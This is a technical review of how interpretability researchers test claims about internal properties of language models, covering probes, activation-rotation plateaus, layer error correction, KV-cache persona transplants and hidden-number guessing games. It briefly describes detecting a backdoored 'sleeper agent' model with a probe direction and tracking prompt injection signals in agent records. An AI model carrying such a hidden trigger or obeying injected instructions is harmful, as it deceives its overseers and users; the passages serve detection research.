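# Persistence, ablation and bistability as tests of a measured internal property of an AI model

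## What is measured inside a model, and what the three tests ask

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a prompt, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. These researchers often claim to have found the trace of some property inside the model, such as whether a statement is true, or whether the model is playing a helpful assistant or a less pleasant character. They can then compute a number for any prompt and name it after the property, but the name may be wrong. Persistence, ablation and bistability are three ways to check it. In a persistence test, researchers see whether the supposed state lasts. In an ablation, they remove what carries the state and watch for consequences. In a bistability test, they look for two states that can each sustain themselves.

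### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a starting vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call the token embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), and both of them add their result to the vector they started from. This running vector is the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

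$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Applied layer after layer, this means that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier modules have added. Researchers can therefore credit each module with its own contribution, and can take that contribution out again. It also means that information stays in the stream by default, until some later module happens to write something that cancels it.

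Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's stream. The MLP works on each token separately, and its units are the model's neurons. Neurons, heads and whole layers all count as components here because a researcher can intervene on any of them.

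After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, it stores them in a key-value cache for later tokens to attend to. In ordinary use, one could recompute the whole cache from the text. But if a researcher alters the activations in the middle of a run, the altered keys and values stay in the cache, and later tokens attend to them even if the written text shows no trace of the change.

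A property rarely has a neuron to itself. Many neurons respond to several concepts that have no obvious connection, so researchers usually look for a direction instead, a vector in the space of activations that stands for one property. A simple recipe is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract one average from the other. To score a new prompt they project its activations onto the result:

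$$m(x) = \langle h_\ell(x), u_\ell \rangle, \qquad u_\ell = \text{average over set A} - \text{average over set B}.$$

Barez and colleagues describe a use of this method by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They built their direction from pairs in which the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, none of which contained the trigger. Even so, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher along this direction than one without it more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of prompt lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them.

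### Property, measure and behaviour

Suppose a research group says it can tell when a model is in a helpful persona. The property is a condition of the model that presumably shapes its answers to many different questions. The measure is a procedure, such as the projection above, taken at a particular layer and averaged over particular tokens. The behaviour is what users see, such as useful answers and a polite tone. The group's claim implies that the measure tracks the property and that the property produces the behaviour.

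Either link can fail without the other failing. The direction may track something that only accompanied the persona in the prompts the group used to build it, such as polite wording or long answers. Or the number may track the persona accurately while other parts of the network produce the answers. A direction can also affect a behaviour without being the only structure that does. Barez and colleagues point out that a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, while other structures that matter just as much for refusal may have gone unnoticed.

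Instead of a simple difference of averages, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. Probes have the same difficulty, but more severely. They depend on information, in the sense that activity correlates with something in the world, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, and much less on use, the role the activity plays later in the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to how researchers build probes. They train the model, freeze it, and then train the probe on its activations. What the model's later layers do with those activations has no effect on the probe's training.

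### An accurate probe for something the model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters a, b and c began with the same letter. The letter c never came first. In one version of the data, they inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings, regardless of the right answer, so it was irrelevant to the task. They then trained a probe to tell from the network's internal vector whether a string contained a c, and its accuracy was well above chance. The probe got worse when they repeated the experiment with smaller internal vectors, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains much of its input.

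The same thing happened with real sentences. The task was now to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help distinguish the answers. The probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was 82.9% for a network of the same design, trained on as much data but in mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word vectors that others had trained beforehand. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, both figures fell to about 63% and still barely differed.

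These were small, older recurrent networks, but there is no reason to think transformers are tidier. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes on the residual stream have recovered a good deal of information that the model's next-token predictions do not show, including the right answer in cases where the model gives a wrong one.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether an existing truth probe reads the same information that Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion parameters, uses to answer. The model had to judge factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of many learned directions ("features"), the researchers compared the features that weigh most in the probe with those to which the model's answer is most sensitive.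 Only about 12% coincided. Removing features from this overlap flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did.

The result is less clear-cut than those figures suggest. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The result also comes from one probe on one model. Unlike the letter c, the probe's direction as a whole does affect behaviour. The study adds that much of a direction's geometry can come from features that barely affect the answer, even when the direction itself has an influence.

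Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a second probe on random labels to see how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. A large difference between the two accuracies is good evidence that the information is in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Studies that intervened on the activations have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which nudging activations with the help of a probe improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which erasing a property that probes could read very well did not necessarily harm the model's performance much.

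Whether a correlation is enough depends on the claim. An alarm for sleeper agents only needs a number that goes up when the trigger is present. But saying that a model has a persona or a preference is a claim about why it behaves as it does, and a correlation is not enough to support that.

### The three questions

**Does the state last or recover?** Persistence covers both lasting after the cause has gone and returning after a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a weight. Suppose a user's first message puts the model into some persona, and the conversation moves on to tax law. To test whether the state lasts, a researcher can check whether the projection onto the persona direction is still high twenty replies later. To test whether it recovers, the researcher can push the activations off that direction and see whether they drift back. But a persona described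 in an operator's standing instructions may last for a whole conversation simply because the instructions remain in the text and every new token can attend to them. The cause is still present in that case, so the fact that the persona lasts tells us little about the state.

**Does anything depend on it?** To test this, the researcher replaces the contribution of a component or direction with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. This check most directly addresses the weakness of probes. Ablating the persona should make the answers lose their helpful character while leaving grammar and factual knowledge roughly the same.

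**Are there two states that sustain themselves under the same input?** A light switch has two stable positions and can stay in either under the same moderate pressure from a finger. A persona would be bistable if the same conditions could leave the model in either of two states, each able to survive small disturbances. Such systems usually show hysteresis, meaning that they switch on and off at different values of the input. In a language model with fixed weights, a forward pass on a fixed text yields one set of activations (up to rounding), so a second state is impossible if "input" means the whole text. The question makes sense if "input" means something narrower, such as the latest message, and the earlier conversation counts as part of the state.

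Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others. Information about the letter c lasted to the end of the network's processing, where the probe found it, even though the task did not require it. A model may need to track whether a subject is singular only until it has produced the verb. Ablating that state before then would have a large effect, but we shouldn't expect the state to last long afterwards. A state can also last and have large effects while fading gradually, with no second stable state.

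### Layers, tokens and training steps

How long a property lasts in a transformer depends on which of three kinds of time is used to measure it. Farid (2026) calls these "clocks" in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

One way to measure time in a model is to count layers within a single forward pass. The residual stream carries the state through between 6 and about 100 steps, each with its own weights. Mathematicians define some ideas, such as an attractor (a state to which a system returns from nearby), by a system's long-run behavior, so only finite-time versions of them apply here.

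Time can also be counted in generated tokens. Each new token starts with a fresh embedding, so information from earlier tokens can reach it only through the text or the key-value cache. Because the text grows with every step, the model never returns exactly to an earlier state. Farid describes a model stuck in a repetition loop as being in an attractor, but this description covers only the most recent tokens.

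The slowest timescale is measured in training steps, and on it the weights carry the state. A persona that survives further training on unrelated data persists in this sense, even if it shows no inertia within any single conversation. The training data and step size typically change during training, so it is hard to say what "the same conditions" would be.

The time scales are nested. Producing one token takes a full pass through the layers, and the weights stay fixed while the model generates. But a finding on one scale does not carry over to the next. Even if the effect of perturbing the stream at layer 10 has vanished by layer 30, the layers in between have computed keys and values from the perturbed stream, and every later token can attend to these in the cache.

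### Where the tests come from

All three tests have precedents in biology. Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word "ablation" from biology in 1975, in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as removing a system's components one by one and evaluating what is left, provided that the removal does not disable the system completely. Interest in persistence owes much to recordings from the early 1970s, in which physiologists found that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys kept firing between the disappearance of a cue and the animal's response. Bistability is familiar from gene regulation. At the same moderate concentration of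 a chemical signal, some bacteria have a set of genes switched on and others have it switched off, depending on their history, and their descendants can inherit that state.

Language model researchers mostly use the tests separately, and there seems to be no established protocol that combines them. Ablation is the routine one. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often follow a probe with this kind of intervention to check whether the component they found is necessary. Farid sees a similar division between the time scales, with three bodies of research on the same models that rarely cite one another.

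## Persistence when activations are perturbed in one forward pass

Within one forward pass, a state can persist only from one layer to a later one. Researchers usually test this by altering the residual stream at an early layer, letting the remaining layers run, and measuring how much difference the alteration makes at the end. In language models, even quite large alterations make little difference. Several less interesting causes would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that the original activation encoded something stable and real.

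### Rotating an activation

The experiment starts with a short text. The researcher runs the model on it and records the residual stream at the last token after an early layer. Call this vector $a$. The researcher then chooses a direction $d$ and rotates $a$ towards it by an angle $\alpha$:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$ and $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. Because the two terms are at right angles, the result is as long as $a$ at every angle, and any effect must come from the change of direction. These are not small nudges. At 40° the new vector is about two-thirds of $\|a\|$ away from the old one.

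Next, the researcher replaces $a$ with $a(\alpha)$, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the result differs from that of the unperturbed run. The measure can be the straight-line distance between the two residual streams near the last layer, or the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. Repeating this for many angles gives a curve of the difference against the angle.

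Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it processed ten-token snippets of web text. The KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started instead from artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

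Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reduce such a curve to one number, the plateau-breaking angle. With $R(\alpha; d)$ for the measured change, it is the smallest angle at which the change exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$\alpha^*(d) = \min\{\alpha : R(\alpha; d) > T\}.$$

The plateau-breaking angle depends heavily on the threshold $T$. They first used a single threshold for all directions, but gave it up because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. The most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70 on one metric. They now compare directions in pairs and set $T$ at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. Angles from different pairs therefore don't share a threshold and can't simply be ranked against each other. A plateau-breaking angle also doesn't show that there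 was a plateau, because a response that rose in a straight line would pass half its maximum somewhere too. Identifying a plateau requires looking at the shape of the curve.

### Where the perturbation goes

A flat output curve may mean that later layers shrank the perturbation, leaving the residual stream close to where it would have been without it. But the perturbation may also have reached the last layer intact without affecting the output, since it stays in the residual stream unless a later module cancels it. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure the stream at the layers between the perturbation and the output.

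Growth of the residual stream can make a perturbed activation seem to recover when no layer has corrected it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that activations from natural text generally get longer from layer to layer. Suppose a researcher adds a perturbation of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10. The perturbed and unperturbed streams are then 27° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. If the stream grows to length 100 over later layers while the perturbation stays the same, the angle falls to 3° and the cosine similarity rises to 0.999.

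This dilution does affect the model's computation. Attention modules and MLPs usually work on a rescaled copy of the stream, so a perturbation of fixed length influences them less as the stream grows. But the same would happen to a perturbation in any direction, meaningful or not. Evidence of active correction should also include a fall in the perturbation's absolute length, measured for instance by its projection onto the direction of the original push.

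Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, followed the perturbation layer by layer in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved in small steps from one activation to the other. At each later layer they computed

$$\frac{\|x-A\|}{\|x-A\|+\|x-B\|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the activations that the two texts normally produce at that layer and $x$ is the perturbed one. If all three vectors merely grow by the same factor, the ratio stays the same. For some pairs of texts the curve was nearly straight throughout. For others, each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, so the perturbed activations were moving towards $A$ or $B$ inside the stream and not just in the output. Fixing the MLP outputs at their average over all the steps removed the plateaus, while doing the same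 to attention had little effect. The ratio is still a relative measure, though. It would also fall if later layers drove $A$ and $B$ apart and the perturbation kept its length.

Dilution is a harder explanation to apply to the results of Finlayson and colleagues, who fed artificial activations into Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models of seven to eight billion parameters. At many layers these activations became shorter, which can only happen if what the layer adds points partly against the residual stream. That is unlikely to happen by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign of attractors, which a later section discusses. However, these vectors were wholly artificial, and a real activation with a modest perturbation might behave differently.

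Whether a perturbation persists may also depend on which token is measured. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a concept's direction to the tokens of one sentence out of ten and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence they had altered. The model was right up to 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, against 10% for guessing, but did no better than chance when it was beyond layer 8. They think the residual stream recovers from late injections before enough layers have processed them. The model answers at the end of the prompt, so when it is right, attention must have carried some trace of the injection there from the altered sentence, even if the injection then faded at the altered tokens.

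### Stable regions

In an earlier study of how plateaus develop during training, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) also moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the pair "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, within which the output is insensitive to small changes, and that similar prompts share a region. However, they divided each curve by its own final value, so a straight line doesn't by itself show that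 the total change was small.

Janiak and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models and steepened during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the regions seem to be learned. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used Gemma-2-9B as their main model for studying plateaus.

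Activations in the same stable region lead to similar predictions for the next token, which makes the regions less useful as evidence for something like a persona. If an activation withstands a perturbation, this may show only that the model is still likely to predict the same next token, such as "quiet".

### Feature-specific error correction

One theory of why plateaus exist starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature produces a little interference along the others. If the model also computes with that many features, it should need a way to suppress the interference while keeping the real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this suppression feature-specific error correction. The theory predicts that a model will be more sensitive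 to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally long push along a mixture of two.

They tested this by measuring plateau-breaking angles for two directions, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and for mixtures of them, and then fitting an exponent $p$:

$$\sin\alpha(\varphi) = \left[\,(\cos\varphi/\sin\alpha_1)^p + (\sin\varphi/\sin\alpha_2)^p\,\right]^{-1/p}.$$

The mixing angle $\varphi$ runs from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). After adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone when $p=2$, but needs a larger perturbation when $p>2$. The main experiment perturbed Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts.

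| Directions | How the researchers chose them | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Most active learned features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | Search for directions with large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
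| PCA | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Any direction with equal probability | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The most informative comparison is between the contrastive and random-difference rows. Both kinds of direction average differences between real activations, but only the contrastive ones come from texts that differ in a common concept. The contrastive mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models, at later layers, with other measures of change, and with the threshold halved or doubled.

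If two directions break the plateau at the same angle, the equation implies that an equal mixture needs a sine larger by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ to break it. For $p=2.42$ the increase is only about 6%, whereas fully independent thresholds would give 41%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the true exponent is higher because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network whose features they knew, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they turned the directions away from the true ones.

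They also interpret the exponent cautiously, because plateaus might come from general robustness acquired in training, or from a mechanism that returns activations to their normal region, without any special treatment of features. In preliminary, unpublished work, they searched for directions with a high $p$ and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Layers that undo each other

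*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that layers also cancel part of what other layers add to the stream in ordinary use, without an outside push. The study compared what each layer added with what the next layer added, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two additions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. For unrelated random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other in this way. In OLMo 7B, the pattern between adjacent layers was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

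Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's addition up or down before the next layer received it, to test whether the next layer was responding to it. The next layer opposed larger additions more strongly. When they removed the addition altogether, the next layer tended to put some of it back, which may be a case of self-repair.

They then approximated the next layer by a linear map. If a direction has eigenvalue $\lambda$, a small push along it comes out of the layer multiplied by $1+\lambda$. They looked at the fifty directions along which the first layer's addition was largest, which together account for a little over 15% of its variance. Many of these had eigenvalues near −1, so the next layer removed them almost completely. Another group had eigenvalues around 0.5, so the next layer amplified them by half. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that one layer writes several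 candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete the wrong two.

Whatever the explanation, some of what a probe reads at one layer may be gone by the next, even without a perturbation. If an injected direction disappears, the next layer may be removing the sort of content it always removes, and then we learn little about whether the model was maintaining a state. This mechanism also cannot fully explain plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel described plateaus.

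### Does resistance show that a property is real?

If a research group pushes a model's activations along a direction for a helpful persona and the output stays the same, this doesn't establish that the persona is robust. The output would also stay the same if no later component used that direction. Similarly, perturbing the representation of the irrelevant letter c in Ravichander and colleagues' toy network would leave the output unchanged if the output layer didn't use it.

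Rotating $a$ towards $d$ also removes some of $a$. About 77% of the original vector is left at 40°, and none of it at 90°. The output will therefore change eventually even if nothing in the model uses $d$, so we should expect a flat stretch followed by a jump from such a direction too.

If anything, a model should resist a push less when it is along a feature the model uses than when it is in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's example, pushes along directions for wealth and gender had a larger effect than random pushes for at least 63% of the texts at every angle. This makes sense because a model that uses gender has to respond when the gender changes.

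To support a claim of persistence, the group needs the persona to survive pushes in *other* directions.

The group can perturb the activations in random directions and check that the projection onto the persona direction stays near its old value or returns to it. They can then push along the persona direction and check that the output changes at a smaller angle than it does for random pushes of the same length. A direction that the rest of the model doesn't use would fail the second check. A preference for one next word could pass both, so the group would also need to show that the direction affects many different answers.

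### What to compare the curve with

For a control using random directions of equal length, random differences between real activations are a fairer comparison than directions drawn evenly from the whole space. Heimersheim and Mendel found that evenly drawn directions had much less effect than random directions that matched the covariance of real activations. Almost any direction built from real text might therefore look special beside the evenly drawn ones.

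Artificial starting points are a useful second control, but results with them conflict. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes plateaus around real activations but not around random points from the same distribution. In the larger models that Finlayson and colleagues studied, artificial activations with matched statistics also lay in regions of low sensitivity, and sensitivity measured only at the activation did not distinguish them from real ones. An untrained copy of the model is another useful control, because if it gives the same curve, the architecture is enough to explain the result.

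Researchers should also repeat the analysis with several thresholds and more than one measure of change. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which perturbation appears to have the larger effect, though the study perturbed the input text and not the activations. With 30% of the text corrupted, random character changes altered GPT-2's generated text most. Its divergence from the original output was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for random token replacements. The order was reversed for negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, with 7.2 for character changes and 8.6 for token replacements. At 5% corruption, character changes scored higher on both measures.

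## Persistence across generated text and further training

Researchers can test whether a state lasts beyond a single forward pass by inducing it, then stopping and continuing to measure it. For example, they might steer a model towards an anxious persona for fifty tokens, switch the steering off, and record the projection onto the persona direction at every later token. If the projection stays high, the persona has outlasted the steering, but a hidden state may not be the cause. The model can still read those fifty tokens, and anxious text tends to continue as anxious text.

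### The half-life of a decaying state

In the simplest case, the measure loses the same fraction of its value with each token. Let $x(t)$ be how far the measure stands above its normal level $t$ tokens after the steering stops. Then

$$x(t+1) = k\,x(t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t) = k^t\,x(0),$$

with $k$ between 0 and 1. The half-life is the number of tokens after which half of the initial value is left. Setting $k^{t_{1/2}} = 1/2$ and taking logarithms gives

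$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln k}.$$

For $k = 0.95$ this is about 13.5 tokens, or roughly ten English words. It is 23 tokens for $k = 0.97$ and 69 for $k = 0.99$, so when a state decays slowly, a small error in $k$ changes the number of tokens a lot.

Forgetting to subtract the normal level makes a state look more persistent than it is. Suppose the measure reads 10 when the steering stops, its normal level is 4, and $k$ is 0.95. The reading falls halfway to normal, to 7, in 13.5 tokens. Someone who ignored the normal level would wait for the reading to halve to 5, which takes 35 tokens. The normal level can also drift as a text gets longer, so it should be measured at the same position in an unsteered run. If $\log x(t)$ doesn't fall in a straight line, no single half-life describes the decay. A steep drop followed by a slow one may mean that two parts of the state are fading at different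 rates.

Individual features do differ in how long their signal lasts. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they looked at the tokens where it was active and asked how much of the extra projection along its direction remained $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{mean projection } \tau \text{ tokens after activation} - \text{overall mean}}{\text{mean projection at activation} - \text{overall mean}}.$$

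If the signal decays by a constant fraction, $R(\tau)$ is $k^\tau$. $R(\tau)$ declined more slowly in ordinary documents than in control documents, which the researchers assembled from sentences from different sources. Some of the persistence therefore depends on a document staying on one subject. An article about football keeps mentioning football, and each mention can activate the feature again, so $R(\tau)$ in ordinary text doesn't show how long the model would hold the state after the subject changed.

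Luo and colleagues then built an autoencoder that learns a decay coefficient $\lambda$ for each feature:

$$h(t) = \lambda\,h(t-1) + (1-\lambda)\,a(t),$$

where $a(t)$ is the feature's activation at the current token. Once $a(t)$ drops to zero, $h$ decays exactly like $x$ above, with $k = \lambda$. Most features ended up with short timescales and a few with long ones. Features with a larger $\lambda$ also had a higher $R(\tau)$ in the language model's own activations, so the coefficients do reflect something about the model.

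However, $h$ is a memory inside the researchers' instrument. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material such as an email. The slowest 1% of features retained a signal of the injection up to 350 tokens later, when the fast features' accuracy had fallen towards chance. But the researchers allow $\lambda$ to go up to 0.999, a half-life of 693 tokens. A feature at that limit would keep 70% of its value after 350 tokens even if Gemma's activations held no trace of the injection by then. They suspect that both this carry-over and renewed activation of the same features contributed. Measuring how long the language model itself holds the signal would require reading $a(t)$ or the raw activations.

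### Three routes from cause to later effect

An effect may outlast its cause for any of three reasons. First, the steered tokens leave altered keys and values in the key-value cache. Second, the model reads the text it wrote under steering, which would influence it even if a person had typed the same words. Third, if the state came from an instruction in the prompt, the model can recompute the state from that instruction at every new token.

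All three physically go through the cache, so "the cache route" here means only the information that would be lost if one recomputed the keys and values from the same text without steering.

To separate the cache from the text, a researcher can vary them independently. In the example of the anxious persona, this takes four runs, all of which continue without steering after the first fifty tokens:

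| First fifty tokens | Their keys and values | What could carry the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Written under steering | Kept from the steered run | Text and cache |
| Written under steering | Recomputed without steering | Text |
| Neutral text | Computed with steering on | Cache |
| Neutral text | Computed without steering | Neither (baseline) |

If the persona is as strong after the cache is recomputed as before, the text is enough to explain it. If the persona also appears when neutral text is paired with a steered cache, the cache carries information that a reader could not see in the text. The effects of the text and the cache may not be additive, and a cache that doesn't match its text may simply make the model incoherent, so the researcher should also check fluency.

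None of these runs has a persona instruction in the prompt. If the researcher uses an instruction instead of steering, they can compute the fifty tokens with the instruction present, then replace the instruction's keys and values with those of a neutral instruction of equal length. Whatever disappears after the swap depended on the model continuing to attend to the original instruction.

### Transplanting a persona's cache

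In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this design on Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model to be a terse emergency nurse and asked why a sourdough starter had died. While it answered, they overwrote its cache with one from a run in which the model played Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp. They then counted Priya's typical expressions, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp".

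Replacing the cache at layers 9 to 20 gave 15.5 of these markers per 100 words, in reasonably varied language. Replacing it at every layer gave 24.8, but the text began to repeat itself ("three months, three months"). Replacing it at layers 1 to 8 gave almost none. These replies were only 50 tokens long, so the researchers also ran a few of 150 tokens. With the cache replaced at layers 9 to 20, the rate was 16.7 markers per 100 words over the first 40 words and 11.9 over the whole reply. The rate fell slightly more, from 17.5 to 11.7, when the model played Priya in the ordinary way, so the drop is not evidence that the effect of the replacement decayed.

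This comparison rests on three transplanted replies and five ordinary ones. It doesn't test whether the persona outlasts its cause, because the method overwrites the cache after every token, which keeps the cause present throughout. To test persistence, the researchers would have to stop overwriting the cache and keep counting the markers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the markers are also a poor measure of a persona. Many of them are hesitations and apologies, so a reply that is breaking down can score as more like Priya.

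Another control comes closer to separating the effect of the cache from that of the text. The researchers ran the nurse's prompt and Priya's prompt over the same sequence of tokens and transplanted keys and values from one run to the other. They measured the residual stream at layer 28 on a scale where positive values mean closer to Priya than to the nurse. Transplanting layers 9 to 20 gave 3.60, compared with 3.83 in the original experiment, where Priya's cache also reflected her own words. Transplanting all layers gave 2.83, compared with 3.96 originally. The internal shift therefore doesn't depend only on imported words. But the shared text came from the manipulated run, so it wasn't neutral, and Priya's instructions were present whenever the model computed her keys and values. The control therefore doesn't separate a state that the model carries forward from one that it keeps deriving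 from the prompt.

Sun and colleagues also steered the residual stream towards Priya at layer 24 or 28. With their stronger controller, the stream at the steered layer had moved back by the next token, covering 98 to 100% of the length of the push in nearly the opposite direction. The architecture alone would have much the same effect, though they describe it as the model restoring its earlier course. A push at layer 28 alters only keys and values computed beyond that point, and the next token's stream reaches layer 28 before any of them can affect it. The push could affect the stream there only by changing which word was chosen. A test for persistence through the cache therefore has to measure a later layer than the one steered.

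### A number that the text never mentions

Guessing games can be used to look for a hidden state without measuring or changing the activations. If a model has settled on a number that neither the conversation nor the instructions reveal, only the cache could supply that number later.

In *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of an integer between 1 and 10, and inserted a reply in which the model claimed to have done so. In separate trials, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on up to 10, asking each question 200 times. If a model has a number and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" should add up to one. For seven models the sum was exactly zero. A few came close to one, such as Llama-3.1-8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when the range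 was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so its sum near one for 1 to 10 looks like luck.

Even a sum of one would be weak evidence, because a model that says "yes" a tenth of the time to each of the ten numbers has the same sum without having chosen one. Models that answer directly can be tested more strictly. The text before the question was identical in every trial, so its activations were too, and any number stored there should have been the same each time. A model that had stored a number should therefore say "yes" to that number and "no" to the other nine.

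In the second game, the models had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 173. The first contradiction most often came after 20 to 30 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 30 to 40 for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues think the models had no object in mind and were trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers, which gets harder as the answers accumulate. If so, any persistence in their answers came through the text of the conversation.

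The third game was a mathematical trick in which the player secretly picks four numbers, then duplicates, moves and discards them until two remain, which must be equal. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 22% of 150 trials, compared with 10% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, reached 39%, but 48 of its 59 correct answers were the number 7, so a bias toward 7 may explain much of its success.

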